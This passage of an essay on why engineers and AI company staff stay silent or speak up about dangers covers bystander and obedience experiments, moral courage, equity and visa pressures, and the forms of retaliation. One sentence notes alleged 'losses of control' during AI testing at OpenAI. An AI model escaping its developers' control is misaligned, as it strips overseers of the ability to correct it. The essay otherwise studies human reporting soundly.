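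It is a mistake to treat survival as strong evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been (24/25)<sup>24</sup>, or about 38%. Suppose an engineer had started out thinking the joint was equally likely to be that dangerous or completely harmless. After 24 safe flights, the probability that it was dangerous would have fallen only to 0.38/(0.38 + 1), or about 27%. This calculation ignores the damaged rings, which were evidence that the joint was not harmless.

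Normalisation can also happen in AI testing. California alleges at least 80 losses of control at OpenAI. If most did no damage, staff could easily have come to see them as a routine nuisance, though the number alone does not show that staff saw them this way.

People also judge how serious something is by watching each other. In an experiment that Latané and Darley published in 1968, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In groups of three real students, somebody reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups. That figure would have been 98% if each student had been as likely to act as a student alone. The students apparently kept calm faces while checking whether the others looked worried, and so reassured each other. Psychologists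 call this pluralistic ignorance. It can also happen in a design review, where engineers who share a doubt may each conclude from the others' silence that the doubt is foolish.

### Taking responsibility

An engineer who is sure a danger is real may still expect someone else to deal with it. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. In another experiment from 1968, students talking over an intercom heard another participant, whose voice was a recording, seem to have a seizure. Eighty-five percent of the students who thought they were the only listener went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% for students who thought there was one other listener and 31% for those who thought there were four. The students could not see or hear how the others reacted, so other people's calm could not have misled them. Many of those who had not gone for help were visibly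 upset.

Diffusion of responsibility is less harmful when people act independently. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of going for help, the chance that at least one goes is 1 − 0.69<sup>5</sup>, or 84%, almost the same as for a single listener. But colleagues rarely act independently. They see each other stay calm, have the same manager, and often have the same reason to think a problem belongs to someone else. A company's safety team can make this worse if everyone else assumes the team already knows about a problem. Most of the 34 people on the teleconference before Challenger's launch could assume that somebody else would tell the officials in charge.

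### The unspoken rules about speaking to a boss

To report a danger, engineers need to know whom to tell and how. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's survey, 78% of engineers and technicians said they would be comfortable reporting unethical behaviour to a professional body if their employer failed to act. But millions of people in engineering roles don't belong to a professional body. The Academy also found that small firms gave their engineers less support for reporting concerns.

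Employees also have ideas about how one may talk to a manager, often without having examined them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, investigated these beliefs in four studies. They began with interviews at a large corporation and used a survey to check whether the beliefs were common elsewhere. They then developed questionnaires to measure five of them. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), on the blog From the pages, lists the five, which amount to the following rules:

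- Managers identify with the way things are done, so they will take criticism of it personally.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up has bad consequences for the person who does it.

The questionnaires helped predict who stayed silent even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other known influences. The rules also suppressed harmless remarks. Edmondson writes in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that she and Detert interviewed more than 230 people at every level of the company and found that they routinely held back good ideas as well as bad news.

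Detert and Edmondson thought that people learn such rules early, from parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll, Neves and colleagues argue in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that workplaces teach them too. They surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations, and found that members of the same team or organisation tended to hold similar rules. The shared rules helped explain people's motives for silence even after the researchers accounted for how open the manager seemed. If a team sees its manager snap at a colleague who questions a deadline, its members may stop questioning deadlines, eventually forget why, and stay silent even under a new, friendlier manager. But the survey did not follow teams over time, so it cannot show that the rules developed this way.

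The rule about data is particularly dangerous in engineering because early warnings rarely come with good data. Roger Boisjoly could not put a number on his concern about the cold. The rule against going over the boss's head would prevent an engineer from meeting Richard De George's condition of exhausting the company's internal channels. A programmer who follows both rules will wait for complete proof and then take it only to the boss, who has the most reason to reject it.

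### What people predict they will do, and what they do

Most people think they would act if they reached the last step. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested this in the Netherlands in 2012. In a laboratory, an experimenter told university students about his earlier research on sensory deprivation, which had traumatized his subjects, causing panic and hallucinations. He now wanted to repeat it with students, and he asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message to recruit fellow students, leaving out the bad effects.

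The laboratory also contained a mailbox and forms from the university's ethics committee. According to the form, researchers should protect participants from psychological harm, and anyone who thought the study broke this rule could tick a box and post the form. A student could therefore comply, refuse to write the message, or report the experimenter.

Of 149 students, 77% complied with the experimenter, 14% refused and 9% reported him. The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Only 4% expected to comply, and nearly two-thirds expected to report the experimenter.

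The researchers found no significant personality differences between the students who complied, those who refused and those who reported the experimenter. But only 14 students reported, so the study could have missed small or moderate differences.

The experiment has other limits that make its 9% reporting rate a poor estimate of how many engineers would report a danger. Each student had only minutes to decide and nobody to consult, whereas an engineer may have months. Students reported by ticking a box, which is much easier than accusing an employer, so real reporting might be rarer. But the stakes are higher when a product could kill someone, which might make reporting more common.

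Participants may also not have believed what the experimenter told them. Bocchiaro and colleagues excluded 11 of their original 160 participants for being suspicious, but others may have kept their doubts to themselves. Caspar (2021) argues in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that this makes results from experiments with cover stories hard to interpret. Volunteers are also unusually obedient in laboratories, perhaps because they came to help with research. In earlier studies, Caspar ordered about 800 volunteers to give other people real, mildly painful electric shocks, and only 21 refused for the other person's sake.

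A larger experiment with a similar script, *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017), tested what makes refusal easier. It divided 600 students at the University of Palermo equally among six situations. This time the experimenter told the students that his career mattered more to him than somebody's safety. The students could refuse to write the message, but the experiment did not measure reporting.

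| Situation | Students who refused |
|---|---|
| Alone with the experimenter | 21% |
| Heard that the previous student had refused | 26% |
| Had just refused a professor's request to give false testimony | 42% |
| Would also have to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Sat with two actors who openly refused | 76% |
| Read a description and predicted their own behaviour | 86% |

Students were more than three times as likely to refuse to write the message when two actors openly objected, but hearing about an earlier refusal made no statistically significant difference. Some students may have given in to the actors rather than followed their own consciences. One admitted that they would have written the message if the two women had not objected. The same pressure can discourage objections in a meeting where everyone else has already agreed to go ahead. The students who faced long meetings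 may also have refused largely to avoid the inconvenience.

The prediction was high partly because asking people what they would do suggests that something is wrong, while the student in the laboratory had to work that out alone. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) compares a small selection of studies using different methods and shows a similar gap. More than 60% of participants chose to report when they only had to imagine a situation, but fewer than 40% did in laboratory studies and in games where reporting cost them real money. The comparison is rough because the situations also differed, but it is a good reason to read surveys of willingness cautiously, including the one in which 94% of British engineers favoured reporting serious effects on safety.

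### Fear and futility

Employees who kept quiet often tell researchers that they feared the consequences or that they thought speaking up would change nothing, a belief researchers call futility.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and most had at some point kept a concern from their superiors. Edmondson reports that the two most common reasons were fear of getting a bad name and fear of damaging relationships at work. The third was the belief that speaking up would make no difference, according to NYU Stern's summary of the research. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* describes separate interviews with working MBA students, 85% of whom had at some point felt unable to raise a concern.

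A sense of futility may keep more people silent about ordinary problems than fear does. James Detert and two colleagues studied 439 full-time employees in 2010. Some Selected Stories' *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* reports that about a quarter had kept quiet about routine matters because speaking up seemed a waste of time, and about a fifth because they were afraid. The study found no statistical difference in silence by sex, education or income. Fear probably plays a larger part when a report accuses someone of endangering lives.

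The difference matters for anyone trying to get people to speak. Let *q* be the chance that a warning changes something, *B* how much the employee values that change, and *C* the cost the employee expects to pay. On a simple calculation, speaking is worthwhile when:

*qB* > *C*

Fear raises *C*, while the belief that speaking up will achieve nothing lowers *q*. A law against retaliation may reduce *C*, but an employee who is certain that nobody will listen has a *q* of zero and no reason to speak if doing so would bring even slight harm. The formula leaves out the duty to speak, which some people feel even when they expect to fail.

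Managers teach employees what value to give *q*. Holger Hjortsvang sent a fifth memo at BART, but most people would have given up before then. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* reports 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational, which showed that managers at every level, not just immediate supervisors, affected whether employees thought it was safe and worthwhile to speak. A helpful team leader may therefore make little difference if the engineers have seen a vice-president ignore the last three warnings.

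Work relationships seem to keep many British engineers from raising concerns. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's survey, 40% said they sometimes had to put work relationships ahead of raising unaddressed concerns, and 36% said their organisation's culture discouraged bad news, a share similar to that in the general workforce. But engineers were considerably more likely than other workers to say they would be comfortable raising unethical behaviour. They seem more confident in themselves than in how their organisations will respond, though the experiments give some reason to doubt that their self-confidence is justified.

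### Fairness against loyalty

Someone who has little to fear may still stay silent out of loyalty. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argue in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* that reporting often forces a choice between two values that most people hold. Fairness requires treating everyone by the same standard, while loyalty requires giving one's own group special treatment. They tested this in five studies with participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online piecework site.

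In the first study, 83 people answered questions about how much they valued fairness over loyalty. They then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to fatally stabbing a shop owner. People who put fairness first were more willing to report, but the correlation was a modest 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness. Willingness also fell steadily as the offender became closer to the participant, from an average of 5.3 on a seven-point scale for a stranger to 4.3 for a close family member.

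In the next two studies, researchers tried to change people's priorities by having them write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Participants then rated how willing they would be to report the same offences. Among 142 people, the average rating was 4.98 for those who had argued for fairness and 4.47 for those who had argued for loyalty. The essays affected willingness to report relatives and friends, but made almost no difference for strangers. A repeat with 151 people presented the essay and the ratings as separate studies to hide the purpose, and found a smaller difference, with averages of 4.67 and 4.30.

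In the fourth study, 135 people recalled a time when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Independent readers found fairness among the reasons given by 72% of those who had reported and 5% of those who had not. They found loyalty among the reasons given by 23% of those who had reported and 49% of those who had not. However, people may have come up with these reasons afterwards, since loyalty is a more flattering explanation for silence than fear.

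Only the final study gave people something to report at the time. In it, 157 participants wrote about fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw a poor piece of work that appeared to be by the previous participant. They rated whether that person had broken the rules and whether the researchers should block them from future studies. The ratings averaged 4.36 in the fairness group and 3.72 in the loyalty group. Fischer and Gollwitzer object that careless typing is hardly immoral and that the ratings measured a wish to punish a fellow worker more than a willingness to blow the whistle. Waytz and colleagues cautioned in a newspaper article that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets.

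The studies are better evidence about reporting a friend than about reporting an employer. An engineer who discovers a faked test may like the colleague who faked it, and loyalty to that colleague could matter a great deal even if the engineer feels none towards the company. Loyalty can also encourage people to speak up. van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers weigh one loyalty against another as well as loyalty against fairness, and that thinking about the larger groups they belong to may make reporting easier. An engineer could think of the passengers or the profession as well as the team.

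### Bad news on software projects

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed that people are slower to pass on bad news than good news, even when they had no part in causing it. They called this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Researchers who study software projects have taken a particular interest in it because managers depend heavily on what programmers tell them. Managers can see that a bridge is only half built, but a program that is 90% complete can look much like one that will never work.

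In 2007, Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed software project managers about their status reports. The managers said they biased the reports 60% of the time, and they were about twice as likely to make a project look better as to make it look worse. They were no more careful on risky projects than on safe ones.

Small distortions add up as a report moves through an organisation. If a tester's warning has to pass through four managers, and each has a 70% chance of passing it on unchanged, it will reach the top intact only about 24% of the time (0.7<sup>4</sup>). This can happen without anyone lying. One manager may change "will fail" to "may fail", and another may add that the team is working on it.

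How much people soften bad news depends partly on the stakes. In a role-playing experiment by Jeff Smith, Keil and Gordon Depledge (2001), people felt more obliged to report a troubled project when its failure would do more damage and when someone had behaved wrongly. People may therefore feel less need to report a dangerous fault caused by an honest mistake than a less dangerous one caused by misconduct.

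Keil and Daniel Robey also described a "deaf effect", in which managers receive a clear warning and do nothing. A programmer who is ignored once learns that speaking up is futile and may not give another warning. Executives then hear less bad news and may conclude that the project is going well.

### Pressures particular to AI companies

Researchers at AI companies face all these obstacles and some additional ones. Many of their concerns are about a future danger whose size experts dispute, so these researchers are more likely to stop at the stage of interpretation. A researcher who worries about a new model may have brilliant colleagues who seem calm. Some will have good reasons, others may be hiding the same worry, and the researcher cannot easily tell which.

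A petition can show people that many colleagues privately share their worry, as "Pacing the Frontier" did for staff across the AI companies. Signing with a thousand others is also safer than speaking alone. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had only 13 signatories, and six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

There is less survey evidence about AI staff than about British engineers. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on labour law, mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they were worried about how their employers were developing AI. The finding does not show how many of the worried employees had told a manager or would go to a regulator.

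Money is a further pressure. AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which can be worth millions. While a company is privately owned, staff can usually sell their shares only when it allows them to, and a damaging disclosure could reduce the shares' value. According to Gantt, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company initially made his equity, worth about $1.7 million, conditional on a promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo spoke out anyway, but people with smaller savings or more dependants might not.

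For some employees, losing a job can mean leaving the country. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens on visas tied to their employer. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual type for skilled professionals, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another employer to sponsor them, change to another immigration status or leave. This is less frightening for the most sought-after researchers, who are in short supply, but a junior engineer whose children are at school in California may not want to risk having to find a new sponsor.

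The belief that one does more good by staying is the hardest reason to assess, and it can be true. OpenAI employees say they helped move the company towards working with state lawmakers, and an outsider could not have written the company's monitoring software. If every worried researcher resigned, the least worried would be left to train the models. A researcher may also reasonably save their influence for a more serious problem.

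The belief that staying quiet preserves a researcher's influence within the company also protects their salary, shares and friendships, so it deserves more suspicion than a belief that goes against their interests. It can also justify silence indefinitely, because the researcher can always expect a more important decision next year. Researchers can test the belief by writing down in advance what the company would have to do before they would object publicly or leave. If the company does it and they find a reason to wait, influence was probably not their real motive. Researchers can also speak out without leaving, as Evan Hubinger did when he publicly supported Jacob Coxon.

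## What moral courage is and who acts on it

Some people speak up despite fear, loyalty and doubt. Psychologists and philosophers call this moral courage, which means acting on a moral judgement despite expecting to suffer for it.

A morally courageous person judges that something is wrong, knows they could suffer for opposing it, and opposes it anyway. A new graduate who emails the whole company about a faulty crane, unaware of any risk to herself, is honest but not courageous. A colleague who worries about the crane but says nothing isn't courageous either. Courage depends on what the person believed when they acted, so an act can be courageous even if the judgement was mistaken or the person never suffers for it.

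*The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer, 2024) describes whistleblowing as a special case of moral courage that always concerns an organisation. Whistleblowing usually is an act of moral courage, but an employee who sends an anonymous tip in the hope of a reward may expect no negative consequences. Moral courage also includes acts that reveal nothing, such as refusing to sign a false test certificate.

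Several other kinds of behaviour resemble moral courage. Suppose an engineer helps to maintain a suspension bridge:

- **Physical courage** is climbing a tower in a gale to secure a loose cable. The engineer risks injury, but nobody opposes the repair.
- **Ordinary helping** is staying late to check a colleague's calculations, which costs only an evening.
- **Recklessness** is telling a newspaper that the bridge is about to fall because of one odd sensor reading, without checking the sensor.
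- **Stubbornness** is still demanding a particular type of steel after independent tests have shown that the alternative is just as safe. The engineer may pay for this with the team's goodwill, but is now defending an opinion rather than the public.

An engineer whose manager decides who is promoted would need moral courage to tell a bridge's owner that the manager had removed mention of a crack from the inspection report.

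### Aristotle on courage and rashness

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes courage as a mean between cowardice and rashness. The coward has too much fear and too little confidence, while the rash person has too much confidence. *Whistle-blowers* (Wiisak, Suhonen and Leino-Kilpi, 2022) applies this account to nurses, treating cowardice as irrational fear and rashness as thoughtlessness.

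The mean between cowardice and rashness depends on the situation. For Aristotle, courageous people fear the right things, in the right way and at the right time, and face them for a good purpose. Closing a bridge on thin evidence can be courageous if it may fall tonight, but an engineer who closes it without a second measurement is being rash if the crack will take ten years to become dangerous. Consulting a lawyer and checking the data before reporting does not make an engineer less courageous, because neither precaution abandons the people in danger.

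Talking boldly about what one would do is poor evidence of courage. Aristotle observed that rash people are eager before a danger arrives and draw back once they are in it. Most of the students who read about the 2012 Dutch experiment expected that they would report the experimenter, but few of the actual participants did.

In his account, deciding how much fear is appropriate takes practical wisdom rather than a rule. That wisdom comes with experience, so a new engineer may need to rely on an older colleague's judgment.

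### Is courage a trait?

If courage were mainly a personality trait, companies could look for it when hiring. Fischer and colleagues collected results from studies of how personality traits correlate with reporting wrongdoing. A correlation of 1 would mean a trait predicted reporting perfectly, and 0 would mean it didn't predict reporting at all.

| How researchers measured reporting | Trait | Correlation |
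|---|---|---|
| Economic game | Honesty and humility | 0.30 |
| People's recollections of reporting | Extraversion | 0.26 |
| People's recollections of reporting | Proactive personality | 0.25 |
| People's recollections of reporting | Agreeableness | −0.05 |
| The 2012 laboratory study | Openness to experience | 0.23 |
| The 2012 laboratory study | Emotionality (being fearful and sentimental) | −0.25 |
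| The 2012 laboratory study | Honesty and humility | 0.02 |

The laboratory study found no statistically significant correlations, but it was too small to rule out moderate differences. Two of its correlations were about as large as those in studies that did find an effect. Even a real correlation of 0.25 would account for only about 6% of the variation in who reports.

The results for honesty and humility are harder to reconcile. Fischer and colleagues suggest that a trait affects behaviour only in situations that bring it out, so different tests of whistleblowing may bring out different traits.

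In a larger study, *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025) gave 724 people a personality questionnaire. A week later they asked them to imagine being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that was cutting costs and discharging patients very early to make room for new ones. Six broad personality dimensions together explained only 3% of the variation in who chose to report. People who thought the hospital's conduct was more wrong were modestly more likely to report it, with a correlation of 0.20. More emotional people were, if anything, more likely to report, the opposite of the pattern in the laboratory. Neither result is secure, but the difference may arise because an imagined scenario carries no real risk to deter fearful people.

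### What whistleblowers care about

Values may matter more than personality. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analysed a 2010 survey of US federal employees. Of the 71,970 people invited, 42,020 responded. About one in ten had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Of these, 1,764 had reported it to someone with authority and 1,312 had reported it to nobody. (The researchers left out those who had told only family, friends or co-workers.)

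The researchers combined dozens of survey questions into 14 factors and tested which factors distinguished the two groups. The table gives the results for seven. The odds of reporting are the chance that someone reported divided by the chance that they did not.

| Factor | Change in the odds of reporting, per point on the scale |
|---|---|
| Concern for others | +32% |
| Understanding of the bodies that handle reports | +16% |
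| Belief that the organisation is fair | +13% |
| Fear of reprisal | No clear change |
| Concern about loyalty | −12% |
| Importance placed on anonymity and protection | −15% |
| Doubts about the seriousness or proof | −17% |

Concern for others had the largest effect, but not an overwhelming one. Among the employees in the comparison, 57% had reported the wrongdoing. For an employee with that average chance of reporting, scoring one point higher on a five-point scale of concern for others would raise the chance to about 64%. Loyalty had a weaker effect, which became statistically uncertain once the researchers accounted for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was.

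Among those who reported, moral concerns did not predict whether they did so inside or outside the organisation. This is evidence against the idea that external whistleblowers care less about others. Of the 359 external whistleblowers, 272 had also reported internally.

The result is less clear than the factor names suggest. The "concern for others" factor included a statement about standing up for other people's rights despite ridicule, which is close to asking people whether they have moral courage. The "loyalty" factor included worries about damaging relationships with co-workers and being seen as disloyal, so it partly measured fear. Employees also answered after they had reported or stayed silent, and those who had reported may have come to see themselves as more caring.

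Dungan and colleagues tried to address the timing problem in a second study. They recruited 150 employed people online and asked about their values and workplaces before mentioning whistleblowing. Concern for others and loyalty were the only factors that predicted willingness to report. When the participants guessed which of 14 factors would matter most, they ranked these two ninth and eleventh, and put fear of reprisal and protection from it near the top. But this study measured only what people said they would do.

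The findings may also apply less well to engineers. In the federal survey, 60% of the wrongdoing was waste, and only 4% was a danger to public health or safety. An employee deciding whether to report a badly managed contract has a less urgent reason to act than one who thinks a train's brakes will fail.

### Intending to report and reporting

Researchers often study people's intentions to report wrongdoing because actual whistleblowers are hard to find. To test how well intentions can stand in for actual reporting, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in all, in a meta-analysis. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to the intention to report than to actual reporting.

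The average correlation between intending to report and doing so was only 0.05, but Bjørkelo and Bye explain in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design* why this is weaker evidence against a link than it seems. The figure comes from just two studies. In one, fast-food workers said whether they would report colleagues who stole or gave away French fries, and whether they had reported any in the past year. The study therefore measured intentions after the behaviour they were supposed to predict. A worker who had reported a colleague and suffered for it might well have decided never to do so again.

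The same problem affects the evidence about fear. In the meta-analysis, the threat of retaliation made people less willing to report but was unrelated to whether they had reported. Dungan and colleagues found the same pattern among federal employees. These surveys can't establish that real whistleblowers are undeterred by fear, because they asked about it after the decision, when some whistleblowers had already suffered retaliation and others had found that nothing happened. Their answers don't show how afraid they were when they decided.

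Job satisfaction is also misleading, since it had almost no correlation with intentions to report (−0.01) but a small positive one with actual reporting (0.19). Satisfied employees may be more likely to report, or those who had reported and still had jobs when surveyed may have been satisfied because reporting went well for them.

A better study would measure people's values and fears first and then wait to see who reported wrongdoing. Bjørkelo and Bye knew of no published field study that had done this. It would also have to be large. If one employee in ten sees wrongdoing in a year, as in the federal survey, researchers would need to follow about 5,000 people for a year to find 500 who saw any. Oelrich objects in *Intention without action* (2021) that researchers keep repeating the warning about intentions without enough evidence for it. The objection is fair, but it does not show that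 intentions are a reliable substitute for behaviour.

Position seems to matter as well as character. The meta-analysis found that people in more senior jobs were more likely to intend to report and to have reported. Bjørkelo and Bye describe a 2012 study in which employees' sense of having leverage in the situation predicted reporting better than a proactive personality did. The odds of reporting were 2.34 times as high for each additional point of leverage and 1.43 times as high for each additional point of proactive personality. Some of those employees may have felt powerful because their report had worked. Still, the finding makes sense, because an engineer who is hard to replace needs less courage to make the same report.

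People differ in how much they care about strangers, and this seems to affect who reports, but nobody has found a personality type that reliably speaks up. The same person can also be courageous one moment and not the next. The three BART engineers took a serious risk by going to a board member, then falsely denied to their managers that they had done it.

### Moral anger

Anger can help someone overcome fear. Aristotle thought that people who act only from rage merely resemble the brave, but that anger becomes courage when a person also acts by choice and for a good purpose.

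*The place and role of (moral) anger in organizational behavior studies* (Lindebaum and Geddes, 2015) distinguishes moral anger from personal anger. The paper defines moral anger as a response to the breach of a moral standard that aims to put the breach right without harming anyone and mainly benefits other people, though the angry person may benefit too. Its example of personal anger is a driver who is late for an appointment and loses a parking space to another car. Its example of moral anger comes from a flight on which Lindebaum and another researcher saw the crew wrongly accuse an elderly passenger of pushing a crew member. They intervened because they thought the crew was treating her unfairly. An engineer who is furious that a manager deleted a failed brake test may also resent that manager over a missed promotion, and the anger can still be mainly moral.

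Lindebaum and Geddes also say that anger counts as moral only if the person acts on it, for example by whistleblowing. This definition makes it hard to use moral anger to explain why people act, because everyone who has it has already acted. Researchers have to measure the feeling separately from the action to find out why one angry engineer reports the deleted test and another stays silent.

Showing anger also has risks. Lindebaum and Geddes criticise organisations that treat angry words as aggression, such as Britain's National Health Service, where staff may class a worried relative's furious complaint as abuse. An employer can treat an employee's angry words the same way. Google cited Timnit Gebru's angry email about its treatment of women and minority staff when it ended her employment immediately. An engineer may do better to let anger motivate the report but not express it there.

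### Measuring moral courage

Much of the work on measuring moral courage comes from health care. The Nurses' Moral Courage Scale has 21 statements, which nurses rate from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me very well"). *Professional competency and moral courage among staff nurses* gives as an example a statement about keeping to professional principles even if colleagues bully the nurse for it. The scale does not transfer perfectly between countries. The version in *Validation of the Korean Version of Nurses’ Moral Courage Scale* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2022) has only 12 statements.

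Nurses tend to rate their own moral courage highly. Wiisak and colleagues, based in Finland, showed nurses a video in which a home-care nurse pockets a patient's medicine, and asked what they would do. The 454 nurses in the analysis rated their moral courage at 8.55 out of 10 on average. But the researchers had invited 30,000 nurses, and they analysed only those who noticed the theft and said they would report it. The average therefore excludes nurses who would have stayed silent, and the study could not compare the two groups. Wiisak and colleagues also warn that participants may have given answers that made them look good.

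Borracci, Ciambrone and Alvarez Gallesio checked for this bias in *Correlations between moral courage scores and social desirability scores among medical residents* (2020). They gave 87 trainee doctors in Argentina two moral courage questionnaires and a test of how much people present themselves in a flattering light. Scores on that test explained only 3% of the variation in scores on one courage questionnaire and less than 1% on the other, while the two courage questionnaires agreed closely.

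This eases concern about vanity, but it doesn't show that people's answers are accurate. Two questionnaires can agree because they share the same mistake, and people can sincerely misjudge how they would behave under pressure. Borracci and colleagues call for research that observes courage instead of asking people about it. A record of the objections an engineer has raised in design reviews would probably be more informative than a score out of ten.

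### When praising courage excuses an organisation

Some ethicists distrust talk of moral courage. In *Must We Be Courageous?*, Hamric, Arras and Mohrmann (2015) discuss a nurse who hesitates to ask a doctor for more sedation for an agitated patient because she fears retaliation. An earlier article had treated her hesitation as a lack of courage. They object that telling people in such situations to be brave can amount to "a backhanded endorsement of oppression", because it draws attention away from a hospital where a routine request is dangerous. Kaebnick (2015) likewise warns in *Good Hospitals*, an editorial on their article, that talk about ethics can hide an organisation's failings.

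An engineering company could give an annual award for speaking up while paying managers bonuses for shipping on time. If an engineer then stays silent about a fault, the company can blame the engineer's character instead of changing the bonuses.

One reply is that organisations also make the opposite mistake. In *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, James Dungan told Chicago Booth that much current advice relies on structural changes, such as making reporting more rewarding, and ignores employees' moral concerns. Better procedures also cannot remove the need for courage entirely, because the people who run a reporting system may be the ones doing wrong, and a dangerous product may ship before anyone can reform the company. Hamric, Arras and Mohrmann accept this and call courage indispensable in some situations.

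Hamric (2015) distinguished requisite courage from heroic courage in the lecture *Must We be Morally Courageous in Patient Care*. Engineers can reasonably expect to need some requisite courage, because telling a senior colleague that a calculation is wrong will always be uncomfortable. If an engineer could lose their career for correcting the calculation, the company is relying on heroism for ordinary safety work. On the night before Challenger's launch, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson had enough courage to confront their managers, who overruled them. Both men would have needed much less courage if a rule had barred executives from reversing a safety recommendation without the engineers' written agreement.

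## What retaliation costs and how common it is

Retaliation is harm that an employer or colleagues do to someone because that person reported something. It is hard to measure because a researcher has to show that the report caused the harm. A researcher can easily establish that an engineer reported a fault in March and received a poor review in June, but not that the report caused the review. Most published figures therefore record what whistleblowers believe happened to them, and these figures range from about 8% to 82%.

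### The forms retaliation takes

Retaliation often begins informally. Colleagues stop inviting the engineer to meetings, or a supervisor starts checking work that nobody checked before. Formal measures may follow, such as a poor review, a refused promotion or a transfer to duller work. If the employer then dismisses the engineer, it can cite the poor review as the reason. Lawsuits and difficulty finding work in the same industry usually come last. Some employers skip the early stages, as BART did when it identified the engineers who had gone to its board.

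Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer on a plant to treat radioactive waste at Hanford, in Washington State, went through most of these stages. In 2010, after he raised safety concerns about the design, his employer, URS, took him off the project and moved him to a basement office with little to do. It laid him off in 2013. URS denied retaliating, but paid $4.1 million in 2015 to settle his lawsuit. He is one of 30 well-known whistleblowers whose cases *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) compiles from interviews and news reports.

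The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals, asked about each form of retaliation in the 2010 survey that Dungan and colleagues later analysed. According to MSPB's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), about 400 employees said managers had punished or threatened them in the past year for reporting something. The table gives the share of this group who experienced each form.

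| Form of retaliation | Share who experienced it |
|---|---|
| Shunning by co-workers or managers | 64% |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 54% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 50% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 46% |
| Denial of training | 40% |
| Denial of promotion | 39% |
| Transfer to a different job with less desirable duties | 29% |
| Demotion | 15% |
| Suspension | 15% |
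| Dismissal | 9% |

The survey did not record the order of events, but the milder forms of retaliation were more common, as one would expect if many cases never reach the later stages. The figure for dismissal is probably too low, because MSPB sampled only current employees and so missed anyone who had lost their job and not returned to a federal one.

Four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's dataset received death threats, including Arnold Gundersen, who had reported problems at the company Nuclear Energy Services.

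Employers can also sue whistleblowers. David Lochridge, another of the 30, was director of marine operations at OceanGate, which built the Titan submersible. OceanGate fired him in January 2018 after he warned that the hull might be unsafe. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and the company sued him and his wife, accusing him of breaking his contract. The two sides settled later that year, and Lochridge dropped his complaint. In 2023 Titan imploded on a dive to the Titanic, killing all five people on board.

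Exclusion from an industry is the hardest form of retaliation to detect, because a company that rejects an applicant rarely has to explain why. Whistleblowers are easier to exclude when an industry has few employers. A civil engineer with a bad reputation at one firm can apply to hundreds of others, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and their staff tend to know each other.

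### Money, health and family

A permanently lower salary can cost a whistleblower more than time out of work. An engineer on $120,000 a year who spent 18 months looking for a job and then earned 10% less for 20 years would lose $180,000 while unemployed and $240,000 from the lower salary, before any legal fees. The three BART engineers took one to two years to re-establish their careers. A whistleblower who sues may also have to wait years for a settlement while paying a mortgage and a lawyer.

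The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe surveyed whistleblowers from many occupations in the 1990s. About two-thirds said their finances had declined severely, and a similar share said employers had blacklisted them in their field. More than four in five described severe depression or anxiety, and about half had problems with their families.

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had exposed fraud by drug companies. Half had stress-related health problems, including panic attacks and insomnia, and six described divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. All 26 had gone to court, often for years, so the strain of the lawsuits may account for some of these problems.

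These figures describe only whistleblowers, so they cannot show how much of the illness retaliation caused. Beri and Baker point out that discovering wrongdoing and deciding whether to report it are stressful too. An engineer who knows a product is dangerous may sleep badly whether or not anyone punishes them. Employers and families should therefore expect a whistleblower to need support well before any dismissal.

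### John Barnett

John Barnett, also in Beri and Baker's dataset, worked for Boeing for about three decades, in his last years as a quality manager at the South Carolina factory that assembles the 787. He complained that workers were leaving sharp metal shavings near wiring and that the factory had lost track of defective parts. The Federal Aviation Administration reviewed the factory in 2017, confirmed that some defective parts were unaccounted for and ordered Boeing to act.

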